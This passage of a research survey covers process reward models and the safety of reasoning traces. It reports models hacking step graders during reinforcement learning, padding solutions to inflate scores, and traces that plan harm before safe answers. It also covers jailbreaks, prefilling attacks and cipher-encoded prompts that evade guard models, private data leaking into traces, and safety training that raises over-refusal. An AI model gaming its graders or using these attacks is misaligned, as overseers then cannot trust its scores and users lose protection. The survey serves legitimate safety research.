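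For each of 500 test problems, another model wrote 1,860 solutions and the process reward model chose the one it scored highest. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

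A smaller experiment comes closer to the question of what a grader reads and what it returns. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels, using the large process reward model in place of people:

| What determined the label | What the small model learned from |
|---|---|
| Final answer | One label per solution |
| Every step | One label per solution: correct only if all steps are |
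| Every step | One label per step, up to the first mistake |

Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and final-answer labels worked worst. Labels made by checking each step and then merging the results into a single label fell in between.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, so a negative tax means the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, qualifies this conclusion with "at least in the math domain" and argues that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse.

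The experiments support only part of this. OpenAI trained the graders but deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, and it judged the solutions they chose by their final answers. The results show that step labels make a grader better at picking out right answers. The experiments did not test whether a model trained with such a grader would also reason more safely. That claim rested on an argument about incentives.

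The finding also seems to conflict with the similar final-answer scores in the DeepMind study. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of step labels grew.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead labels each step automatically, using only the problem's correct final answer. A language model completes the solution eight times from that step. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise.

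Wang and colleagues trained a process reward model on hard labels and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with an outcome reward model.

The procedure labels a step by its potential to lead to the right answer, which is an estimate of V(z), the average reward after a partial trace. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this makes the grader a value model, which predicts future success, although it is meant to judge whether the current step is correct. These can differ when a model makes a mistake and recovers. If a model recovers from a certain kind of wrong step only 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will still reach the right answer in 57% of cases, and in each of those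 cases the wrong step gets a hard label of 1.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same kind of grader on labels from different sources. They then tested how well each grader located the first error in a solution and how often it picked a solution with the right answer from a set of eight.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Locating the first error (F1 score, out of 100) | Right answers when choosing from eight |
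|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. A developer who compared these graders by final answers alone would choose the one worst at finding wrong steps, though the differences in the last column are small and a plain majority vote got 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions where the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a grader trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

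Applied to safety, the same procedure would label a step by how often the model goes on to refuse. If a model refuses after only 40% of traces that plan when to pick up the flatmate's phone, at least one of eight continuations would end in a refusal 98% of the time, so nearly every one of these steps would get a hard label of 1. The problem would be visible in the soft labels, which would average 0.4. But if the model refuses after 96% of harmful traces, all eight continuations would end in a refusal 72% of the time, giving those steps a perfect soft label too.

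Most later methods still depend on the final answer. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes labels from continuations as "anchored to the final target" and notes that a newer method, PRIME, derives its step rewards directly from outcome labels, without separate labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead bases its step labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean checks the step itself, but no comparable program can check whether a sentence is harmful.

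### How models exploit step graders

A grader's mistakes do less harm when it only chooses among finished solutions, because each mistake affects one choice and leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, every mistake that gives a response a high score makes similar responses more likely, and over thousands of updates the model can drift towards whatever the grader overrates.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, explain why step graders are vulnerable to this. Developers usually train the grader in advance on a fixed collection of solutions. During reinforcement learning, the model starts to write solutions unlike any in that collection, especially on hard problems, and the grader often misjudges them.

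The way a reward combines step scores can create another loophole. If it averages them, one worthless step among five leaves a score of 0.8, but one among fifty leaves 0.98, so a model can raise the score of a flawed solution by adding trivial correct steps. Multiplying the scores closes this loophole but rewards very short solutions.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, observed that in training runs with existing step graders, the reward kept rising while accuracy on the task fell. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that taking step scores at face value may reward fluent but wrong solutions.

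DeepSeek-AI gave up on process reward models partly for this reason and partly because steps are hard to define and check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes these graders as good at re-ranking finished responses and guiding a search, which is how OpenAI had used its own. But DeepSeek-AI considered hacking inevitable in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the grader to keep up would take more resources and complicate the process, and the company found the benefits small compared with the extra computation. It also wrote that its failures do not show that the approach cannot work.

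A developer can avoid a learned grader by comparing the model's steps with a reference solution, as *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does on GSM8K. A model has fewer ways to exploit this comparison, but it may lose points for a valid method that the reference does not use.

### Combining step scores with answer checks

Since 2025, several groups have used the answer check, which is reliable but coarse, to constrain the step grader. Ye and colleagues, one of these groups, first had Anthropic's Claude judge 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with correct answers. One example asks for the fewest weighings that will identify a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model's solution begins by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides would be unequal even without a counterfeit, so the weighing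 cannot support the deductions that follow, but the solution still ends with the correct answer, 2.

Their method, PROF, uses step scores to decide which solutions the model trains on:

1. The model writes more solutions to a problem than training will use.
2. A program checks the answers, and a process reward model scores the steps.
3. Among solutions with right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps the lowest-scoring ones or a random selection.
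4. GRPO trains on the remaining solutions, with a reward for the answer alone.

The step scores never enter the reward, so the model has less to exploit, though training still favours solutions that the grader scores highly. PROF's final accuracy was over 4% higher than that of methods that blend the two rewards, and it still outperformed the baselines by almost 2% when computation and group sizes were equal. The filter removed 66% of the flawed solutions with right answers. This is less precise than it appears, because the filter discarded half of all the solutions with right answers, and discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones. Filtering reduced the flawed share of solutions with right answers from 26% to about 18%.

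For the four responses to the flatmate request, an ideal version of PROF would discard both mismatches, B and D, so training would not reinforce a harmful trace that ends in a refusal. GRPO would then compare the two remaining responses, reinforcing the safe trace that ends in a refusal and suppressing the harmful trace that ends in instructions. But if all the responses refuse, those that survive the filter have the same reward, so the advantages are zero again and PROF cannot make training suppress a harmful trace.

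The approach in *Linking Process to Outcome* ties the step scores to the answer mathematically. A grader estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability of a right answer:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\big(1 - h(t)\big) = \log P(\text{right answer})$$

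If three steps have h values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.02, their rewards are −0.01, −0.69 and −0.02, so the middle step gets most of the penalty. The estimated probability of a right answer is 49%. Padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise the total reward, because no step's reward can exceed zero. In reinforcement learning, the method was less vulnerable to hacking than earlier graders and performed as well as training with checked answers. When the grader guided a search through up to 100 partial solutions per problem, a small Qwen model solved 63.0% of a 500-problem MATH test, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative.

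This robustness comes from defining a bad step as one that rules out a right answer. A model can still refuse after planning how to take someone's phone, so a safety grader built on the same definition would give the plan a reward close to the maximum, which is zero.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps* relies on the answer more loosely. Its method, PROGRS, adjusts step scores according to whether the answer is right, which removes the grader's systematic bias on wrong solutions, and gives less weight to unstable scores. It improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. Because PROGRS treats the scores as relative, a safety version could compare the traces of refusals with one another and distinguish safe traces from harmful ones even when every response refuses. However, it would need a grader that can tell harmful steps from safe ones, and the paper notes that tasks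 without checkable answers need some other way to sort responses.

### Whether answer-only training improves the steps by itself

Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that answer-only rewards also improve reasoning, because they tested their theorem on real models. They started from a puzzle about pass@K, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in K attempts. Other researchers had found that a base model, given enough attempts, catches up with the same model after reinforcement learning, which suggested that training only helps the model find solutions in fewer attempts.

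Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were right answers with flawed reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a small DeepSeek model, which read each solution several times, accepted the reasoning. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B trained with answer-only rewards stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Rewarding only final answers also improved reasoning in their own training run, where the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first training steps and kept rising.

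The improvement was incomplete, though. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. On harder questions, right answers increased faster than right reasoning. This would be expected from saturation, because when every answer in a group is right, they all earn the same reward. The benefit was also less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

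The DeepMind results are less favourable but do not contradict these. When Uesato and colleagues added answer-only rewards to the model that had imitated human solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of right answers with wrong steps rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not statistically significant. For the model that started from five examples, they measured step errors only after reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell whether training raised or lowered the rate to 19.8%. They also used older models and much shorter training. On balance, answer-only rewards probably improve mathematical reasoning, at least while the model still gets some answers wrong.

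### Why harmful steps differ from wrong ones

That improvement depends on wrong steps making right answers less likely. In mathematics they usually do, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. If the model had worked out 7 masks a day for Tyrion, it would have answered 14. But a model can refuse a request without using anything from the plan it has just written. Spelling out the plan might even make a refusal more likely, by making the intrusion more obvious, and then an answer-only reward would reinforce the plan.

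Uesato and colleagues expected this difference in 2022. They wrote that in mathematics, incorrect reasoning usually gets in the way of a correct answer, while in other domains undesirable behaviour can help achieve a highly rated outcome. Their example was an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction.

The labelling rules used for mathematics do not work well for safety. Annotators of mathematical solutions could stop at the first mistake because a solution that builds on it is already invalid. A reasoning trace that starts to plan snooping on someone can recover by recognising the invasion of privacy, and a rule that marks everything after the first bad step as bad would penalise that recovery. A safety grader therefore has to judge each passage on its own content. AURA, a process reward model for safety, is an attempt to do this.

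## DeepSeek-R1 and other open models: harmful reasoning before a safe answer

The more often traces and answers differ in safety, the more a safety grader gains by reading the trace. Researchers have mostly measured how often this happens in open models, because anyone can run them and read everything they write. Estimates range from fewer than one response in a thousand to more than half, largely because the studies count different things.

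### The first count, on DeepSeek-R1

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* appeared in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1 and to R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek-AI had trained on R1's responses. They separated each reasoning trace from its answer and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge both with the same instructions. For three of the four sets of requests, a text counted as safe only if it contained no information that would help with the harmful request.

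| Requests | R1: safe answers | R1: safe traces | R1-70B: safe answers | R1-70B: safe traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 that break laws or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| 377 for help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| 500 to misuse a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| 810 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

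The traces were less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons. The share of responses with a harmful trace and a safe answer is at least the difference between the two rates, because responses with a safe trace and a harmful answer reduce that difference. On the jailbreaks, at least 14.3% of R1's responses had a harmful trace before a safe answer. These made up at least 43% of its safe answers, compared with at least 6% on the requests that break laws or policies.

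Most of R1's harmful traces led to harmful answers, however. On the jailbreaks, 81.1% of its traces were harmful. If every harmful answer followed a harmful trace, R1 answered safely after all of its safe traces but only 18% of its harmful ones. That gap of 82 percentage points is the largest these figures allow. With a gap that large, a reward on answers alone would also strongly favor safe traces, unless the gap comes mainly from differences between requests.

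The researchers found two main kinds of hidden risk. In the more serious kind, the model works out harmful content and then refuses. Asked how to break into the United Nations' network, one R1 model considered phishing and attacks through suppliers before noting that this would be illegal. In the milder kind, the model notices the risk early and looks for a safer way to help. Asked how to reword articles to get past plagiarism checkers, it thought about legitimate ways to paraphrase. GPT-4o rated both traces as less safe than the final answers, but many people would call the second good reasoning. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds, so its figures are best read as an early sign that traces need their own tests.

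### Safe answers without an understanding of the risk

Risk-blind traces need a different test. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, built one from 2,000 requests in nine risk categories, including privacy, violence, property crime and rumours. People annotated each request with the risks it contains, which gave the judge a list to compare the trace with. The requests come in three types:

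- **Over-sensitivity:** the request mixes a risky part with a harmless part that looks risky, and the model may treat both as dangerous.
- **Cognitive shortcut:** the request contains several risks, and the model may notice only the most obvious.
- **Risk omission:** the request contains a subtle risk, and the model may miss it.

Each model responded five times to every request. For response i, let sᵢ be 1 if the answer is safe and tᵢ be 1 if the trace identifies all the risks correctly. With k = 5, the scores for a request are

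$$\text{Safe@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \qquad \text{Think@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i$$

and the benchmark averages them over all requests. Two stricter scores, Safe@k and Think@k, count a request only if all five responses pass.

Think@1 does not measure whether a trace is harmful. Suppose a user wants to read a flatmate's messages and then impersonate the flatmate. A trace that objects to the invasion of privacy but overlooks the impersonation gets a 0, even if it contains nothing that would help the user snoop. A low score therefore mostly indicates traces that overlook risks, though on the over-sensitivity requests it can also mean that the model saw a danger where there was none.

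| Model | Safe@1 | Think@1 | Over-sensitivity | Cognitive shortcut | Risk omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% | 38.0% | 52.7% | 20.8% | 67.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 93.0% | 37.2% | 60.6% | 17.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98.3% | 30.8% | 52.0% | 11.4% | 62.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 86.7% | 23.5% | 49.6% | 10.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.1% | 5.9% | 25.1% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

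The last three columns give Think@1 for each type of request. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall Think@1 of the 19 models, at 38.0%. Since 94.6% of its answers were safe, at least 56.6% of its responses gave a safe answer after reasoning that did not correctly identify the risks. The model identified the risks correctly in all five responses for only 16.2% of the requests.

These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues first tried the requests on five models and kept only the requests for which at least three models gave a safe-looking answer with faulty reasoning. This selection raises Safe@1 and lowers Think@1. All five models, including DeepSeek-R1, are among the 19 in the final test.

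DeepSeek-R1's overall score also depends on the mix of requests. The published percentages imply that about 1,200 of the 2,000 requests are cognitive shortcuts, on which a trace counts as correct only if it names every risk. If the three types counted equally, DeepSeek-R1 would score 47%. On the subtle risks, which are closest to true risk-blindness, its traces were right about two thirds of the time.

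Some of the labels are also debatable. In the paper's example of over-sensitivity, a user wants to launder money for a drug business and also asks how to ship restricted items legally. The benchmark counts it as an error that the model treats both parts as criminal, but the model's inference seems reasonable because the business sells drugs.

Still, the results show that when models nearly always answer safely, their answers are a poor guide to their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between Safe@1 and Think@1, but it comes mainly from small models that score low on both. Among the ten models with a Safe@1 above 90%, the correlation is about −0.3. Grading only the answers would have ranked Qwen3-30B-A3B above DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1's traces identified the risks more often.

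Telling models to check for risks made their answers safer and their risk analysis more accurate. Training Qwen3 models on example traces that spell out the risks also helped, but much less in large models than in small ones. Qwen3-32B's Think@1 rose from 34.0% to 36.5%, but its score on the over-sensitivity requests fell from 57.0% to 49.8%. Both methods made models more likely to see danger in harmless material, which can lead them to refuse harmless requests.

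### Leaks and escapes

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, looked for severe harm on a much larger scale. They gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models, including closed ones that they could use only through a developer's interface. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored every trace and every answer on 20 safety principles, such as physical harm, privacy and legal compliance. Scores ran from 1 for safe to 5 for a critical risk. The researchers averaged the judges' scores on each principle and counted a text as unsafe if any of these averages was at least 4. This gives four possible outcomes:

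| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | Safe | Escape |
| Unsafe trace | Leak | Unsafe |

In a typical leak, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B, a small open model, how to poison a person's food. The trace covered doses and ways to hide the taste, but the model then refused in its answer and advised contacting emergency services. A grader that checks only the answer misses this leak. In an escape from the same model, a user asked for recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. The trace discussed the game's world, but the answer included instructions for real incendiary and explosive devices, which the same grader catches.

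Both were rare. Leaks averaged 0.56% of responses across the 15 models and escapes 0.32%.

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.06% is about 25 responses in 41,000, while the 2025 study implies a minimum of 3% to 14% for the same model. Both results can be right, because GPT-4o had to flag anything that helped a harmful request in the 2025 study, whereas Li and colleagues counted only severe violations. Their prompts also include ordinary conversations, and most responses scored close to 1 on every principle.

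Li and colleagues emphasise that traces were on average more severe than answers in all 15 models. The largest difference, for Gemini Pro 3.1, was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over 20 principles makes such differences look small, since a trace that scores 5 on one principle and 1 on the other nineteen averages only 1.2. A reward based on that average would barely reflect a critical violation, even though both judges had read the trace.

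They also tested three small open models on two sets of 2,000 prompts. In four of the six comparisons, severe harm was more common in answers than in traces. On one set, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote 336 unsafe traces and 425 unsafe answers.

### Private data and harmless questions

Mismatches are much more common when the model has to keep something secret. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether open models would reveal other people's protected records. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed such information in the trace but not in the answer.

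For Qwen3-8B, turning on the reasoning mode reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%. But 65% of its replies revealed protected information in the reasoning or the answer, so overall exposure rose by 10 percentage points. A grader that read only the answers would have recorded an improvement of 13 points. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked anything in its answers, but half of its replies exposed records when the reasoning was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

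One reason is that models copy out the information they are working with. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) examined 100 leaks in reasoning traces and 100 in answers. The leaks in traces came mainly from mechanical recall, such as writing down the user's age while thinking about the request. The leaks in answers had more varied causes, which suggests that they do not simply follow from leaks in the trace. If so, training a model to keep private information out of its answers could leave its traces largely unchanged.

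Some tasks give the model a secret to protect. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a case in which an open model had to guard a password unless the user supplied it. When the model compared a user's guess with the real password, it sometimes wrote the real one in its trace. The model's developers saw similar problems in several proprietary models.

*More Sail than Ballast*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that reasoning models also bring up dangerous knowledge when they deal with sensitive but legitimate topics. When asked to explain the chemistry of lewisite, a chemical weapon, they analysed its synthesis in their reasoning traces without recognising the risk.

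Rewarding refusals doesn't help here, because the right response is a useful answer that leaves out the synthesis. The study proposes a reward that puts safety first but also depends on how helpful the response is and how faithful its reasoning is. In the study's experiments, the method improved safety and reduced over-refusal.

### Thinking modes and model size

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so *SafeRBench* used them to test whether reasoning makes the same model safer. The test used 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six categories and three levels of risk. Reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and in the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, but safer in mid-sized models.

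The researchers attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model finds a legitimate purpose for a harmful request. The traces of Qwen3-235B-A22B fit this explanation. Directly harmful text made up 16.6% of their tokens, compared with 3.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model also recognised the user's intent less often, in 71% of cases compared with 93%.

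But the evidence that large models become less safe comes from a single model, and *Beyond Safe Answers* does not show the same pattern. In that paper, Qwen3-235B-A22B gave safe answers 97.5% of the time and had the highest Think@1 of any Qwen3 model, at 35.3%. DeepSeek's models became steadily safer with size in *SafeRBench* itself. Size alone therefore seems a poor guide to whether reasoning will help.

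Across the 19 models in *SafeRBench*, those with more harmful text in their traces also gave riskier answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Li and colleagues provide a more direct test of that link by steering models, which means shifting their internal state, as they read the prompt, away from states recorded for unsafe examples. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, steering reduced unsafe traces by 44% and unsafe answers by almost the same amount on one set of prompts. In MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, it reduced unsafe traces by 77% but unsafe answers by only 24%. Steering can affect the answer directly as well as through the trace, so the test can't isolate the trace's effect. Even so, the MiMo result suggests that harmful traces are not the main cause of harmful answers in that model.

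### How reliable the judges are

Nearly all of these figures depend on language models as judges. Three of the studies compared their judges with people:

| Study | Judge | What was compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Whether a response has both a safe answer and a correct trace | 93.7% |
| *SafeRBench* | GPT-4o | Labels for short passages of traces | 89.4% |
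| Li and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 | Scores from 1 to 5 for traces | 84.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 | Scores from 1 to 5 for answers | 86.7% |

Human raters in Li and colleagues' study gave traces the same score only 80.9% of the time, so the judges agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrongly passed about as many responses as it wrongly failed. The precision and recall figures imply that it passed 31.5% of the responses and the human experts passed 30.9%. The choice of judge matters, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the same experts only 82.8% of the time.

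The judges are accurate enough to show that many traces fail to identify the risks, but not to measure very rare events. If a judge wrongly flagged the trace in 0.1% of safe responses, it would report 41 false leaks in 41,000, more than the total for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues checked their judges on 80 samples, far too few to rule out an error rate that low. Both judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, also scored their own responses, because they were among the 15 models.

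A judge may also mistake a discussion of danger for harmful content. A careful refusal often has to mention what could go wrong, and the plagiarism example shows how a judge can mark down a trace that does this. *SafeRBench* reduces the problem by splitting traces into passages and labeling directly harmful content separately from warnings that a request breaks a norm. Leaks of private records are easier to judge because the judge only has to check whether the protected information appears in the trace.

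In *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three language models labelled the prompt, trace and answer as safe or unsafe and had to quote the words that justified each label. The majority decided the label, and a program checked that the quoted words appeared in the text. If no usable quotation remained, people labelled the text. The quotations make the labels easier to check, but a genuine quotation can still come from a harmless warning. Each annotator also labelled all three texts together, so a refusal in the answer could influence how it judged the trace.

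Of the 5,000 responses in the benchmark, 46% had unsafe traces and 45% had unsafe answers. These rates are not typical of open models, because two of the four models that generated the responses were versions edited to suppress refusals. Wu and colleagues included those two to obtain a wide range of behaviour.

The benchmark is more useful for showing how well automatic filters judge traces. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models, which developers use to block unsafe text. On the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, the guards averaged 75.8 out of 100 for prompts, 70.5 for answers and 66.3 for traces. The guard that did best on traces missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones. If 5% of a model's traces were harmful, almost four in five of that guard's warnings would be false alarms, so using it to reward traces would often penalise safe reasoning.

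Its F1 score on traces also fell from 84.3 to 38.9 when the original prompts were in a simple code such as a Caesar cipher.

### Models whose traces are hidden

These results apply less clearly to models whose developers hide the trace. The 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1 found that OpenAI's o3-mini gave much safer answers, but it could not compare the two models' traces because OpenAI hides o3-mini's. Zheng and colleagues tested mostly open models for the same reason. The three closed models they tested did show their traces and scored 28.8% to 37.2% on Think@1, similar to the larger open models.

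Li and colleagues found leaks in all five models they class as closed, at rates from 0.03% to 0.49%, which suggests the pattern is not limited to small open models. They could judge only the reasoning visible to them, and a developer can summarise or filter a trace before anyone outside the company sees it, so the rate in the full traces could be higher.

Hiding a reasoning trace keeps its contents from users, but harmful content in the trace can still do damage if the system stores it in a log that others can read or passes it to a tool. Traces that fail to recognize a risk are just as worrying when hidden.

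### What could cause the mismatch

None of these studies shows that answer-only rewards cause the mismatch. DeepSeek-R1 is a poor example of such training because its safety grader also evaluated the trace. R1-70B learned by imitating R1's responses, and on the jailbreaks the gap between its traces and answers was almost as large as R1's (13.4 points compared with 14.3). It may have copied the mismatch from R1, in which case a model can show the mismatch without being trained directly with reinforcement learning.

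Zheng and colleagues suggest a different cause. Developers train models on many safety examples that resemble public tests, and the models may memorise what the requests in these examples look like and refuse them without understanding the risk. This could happen even if the models were trained only by imitation.

A reward based only on the final answer would not correct such habits as long as the answers were safe, so it could explain why mismatches persist even if it did not cause them.

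## SARA and RECAP: rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xiangyu Zhou and colleagues at Wayne State University, comes closest to directly testing answer-only rewards. It compares SARA with RECAP on two open models. Both methods reward safe answers, but only SARA also rewards the reasoning trace.

### DSAR, a measure of mismatches

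Zhou and colleagues call a mismatch "deceptive safety alignment" and its frequency the deceptive safety alignment rate, or DSAR. For n responses to harmful requests, it is

$$\text{DSAR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[t_i \neq s_i\big]$$

where tᵢ is 1 if the trace is safe, sᵢ is 1 if the answer is safe, and the bracket counts 1 whenever the two differ. Despite the name, a mismatch is not evidence that the model intends to deceive anyone.

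Qwen3Guard, a guard model, labels the answers. A trace counts as safe if Qwen3Guard finds it harmless as a whole or if a second judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, finds at least one safety-aware sentence in it. Such a sentence must recognise that the request is harmful and use this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. The paper separately reports the share of traces with a safety-aware sentence.

The second test makes DSAR lenient. The harmful trace about the flatmate's phone ends with "But this invades someone's privacy, so I should decline." That sentence is safety-aware, so the trace would count as safe despite the plan above it, and DSAR would not record a mismatch. DSAR mainly detects harmful traces in which the model never objects to the request.

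Zhou and colleagues measured DSAR in five existing models, with ordinary prompts and under a prefilling attack, in which an attacker supplies the opening of the trace and the model continues it. They used StrongREJECT and 500 requests from another collection, SafeChain. The three models whose names start with "DS" are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek-AI trained further.

| Model | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, attacked | SafeChain | SafeChain, attacked |
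|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8% | 37.4% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| DS-Llama3-8B | 23.6% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 33.2% | 15.0% | 34.4% |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

The attack raised DSAR in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was DS-Qwen2-14B on StrongREJECT, where the attack still reduced safe answers from 61.0% to 53.7% and safety-aware traces from 65.8% to 32.9%. A harmful trace that ends in a harmful answer is not a mismatch, so a consistently unsafe model can have a low DSAR.

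DSAR also adds the two kinds of mismatch together. A check of 100 responses from DS-Qwen2-14B to ordinary prompts makes it possible to separate them. These are the automatic labels:

| | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 63 | 5 |
| Harmful trace | 13 | 19 |

In most of the mismatches, a harmful trace preceded a safe answer. The model answered safely after 93% of its safe traces and 41% of its harmful ones. Differences between requests could explain much of this gap, as with DeepSeek-R1.

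### RECAP: flawed reasoning in training, rewards on the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, ruled out that explanation by keeping the requests the same and changing the trace. When they made four DeepSeek-trained models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's traces, the average share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 58% to 37%. When the weakest model continued from the openings of the safest model's traces, its share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51%.

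The researchers, most of them at Meta, concluded that models follow whatever reasoning they start from and rarely recover from a bad start. RECAP trains them to recover:

1. A weakly trained model writes openings that go along with harmful requests. An overcautious model writes openings that head towards refusing harmless ones.
2. Training inserts these openings, up to 500 words each, into the traces for half of the safety-related prompts.
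3. The model continues the trace and writes an answer.
4. A grader scores the answer without reading the trace.
5. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, updates the model on the words that it wrote itself.

DAPO discards any group in which all the answers score well or all score zero. The flawed openings probably make such groups less common, because a model that starts by going along with a request often fails to correct itself. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe openings instead, the model was less safe than with plain answer-only training. They suggest that it could earn high rewards by following the opening, without learning to correct itself.

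On WildJailbreak, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave 24.4% safe answers before training, 72.9% after plain answer-only training and 88.8% after RECAP. Under a prefilling attack on StrongREJECT, the figures were 45.1%, 79.2% and 98.7%. On WildJailbreak, where nobody tampered with the reasoning, 74.2% of traces contained self-reflection after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after plain training. A reward that depends only on answers can therefore change how a model reasons.

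It cannot make the model reconsider early, though, because a late change of mind earns the same reward as an early one if the answer is equally safe. Under attack, 12% of first self-reflections came in the last quarter of the reasoning that the model wrote itself.

In a harsher test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with flawed reasoning, so the model had to answer immediately. After RECAP, the Llama model still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after plain training. This is valuable protection against attackers, but it also nearly closes the gap in refusal rates that an answer-only reward depends on.

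### SARA: half the reward for the trace

For harmful requests, SARA uses the reward

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{cot}}\,R_{\text{SA}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{ans}}$$

R_cot and R_ans are safety scores between 0 and 1 for the trace and the answer, both from IBM's Granite Guardian. The third score depends on how early the trace recognises the harm:

$$R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

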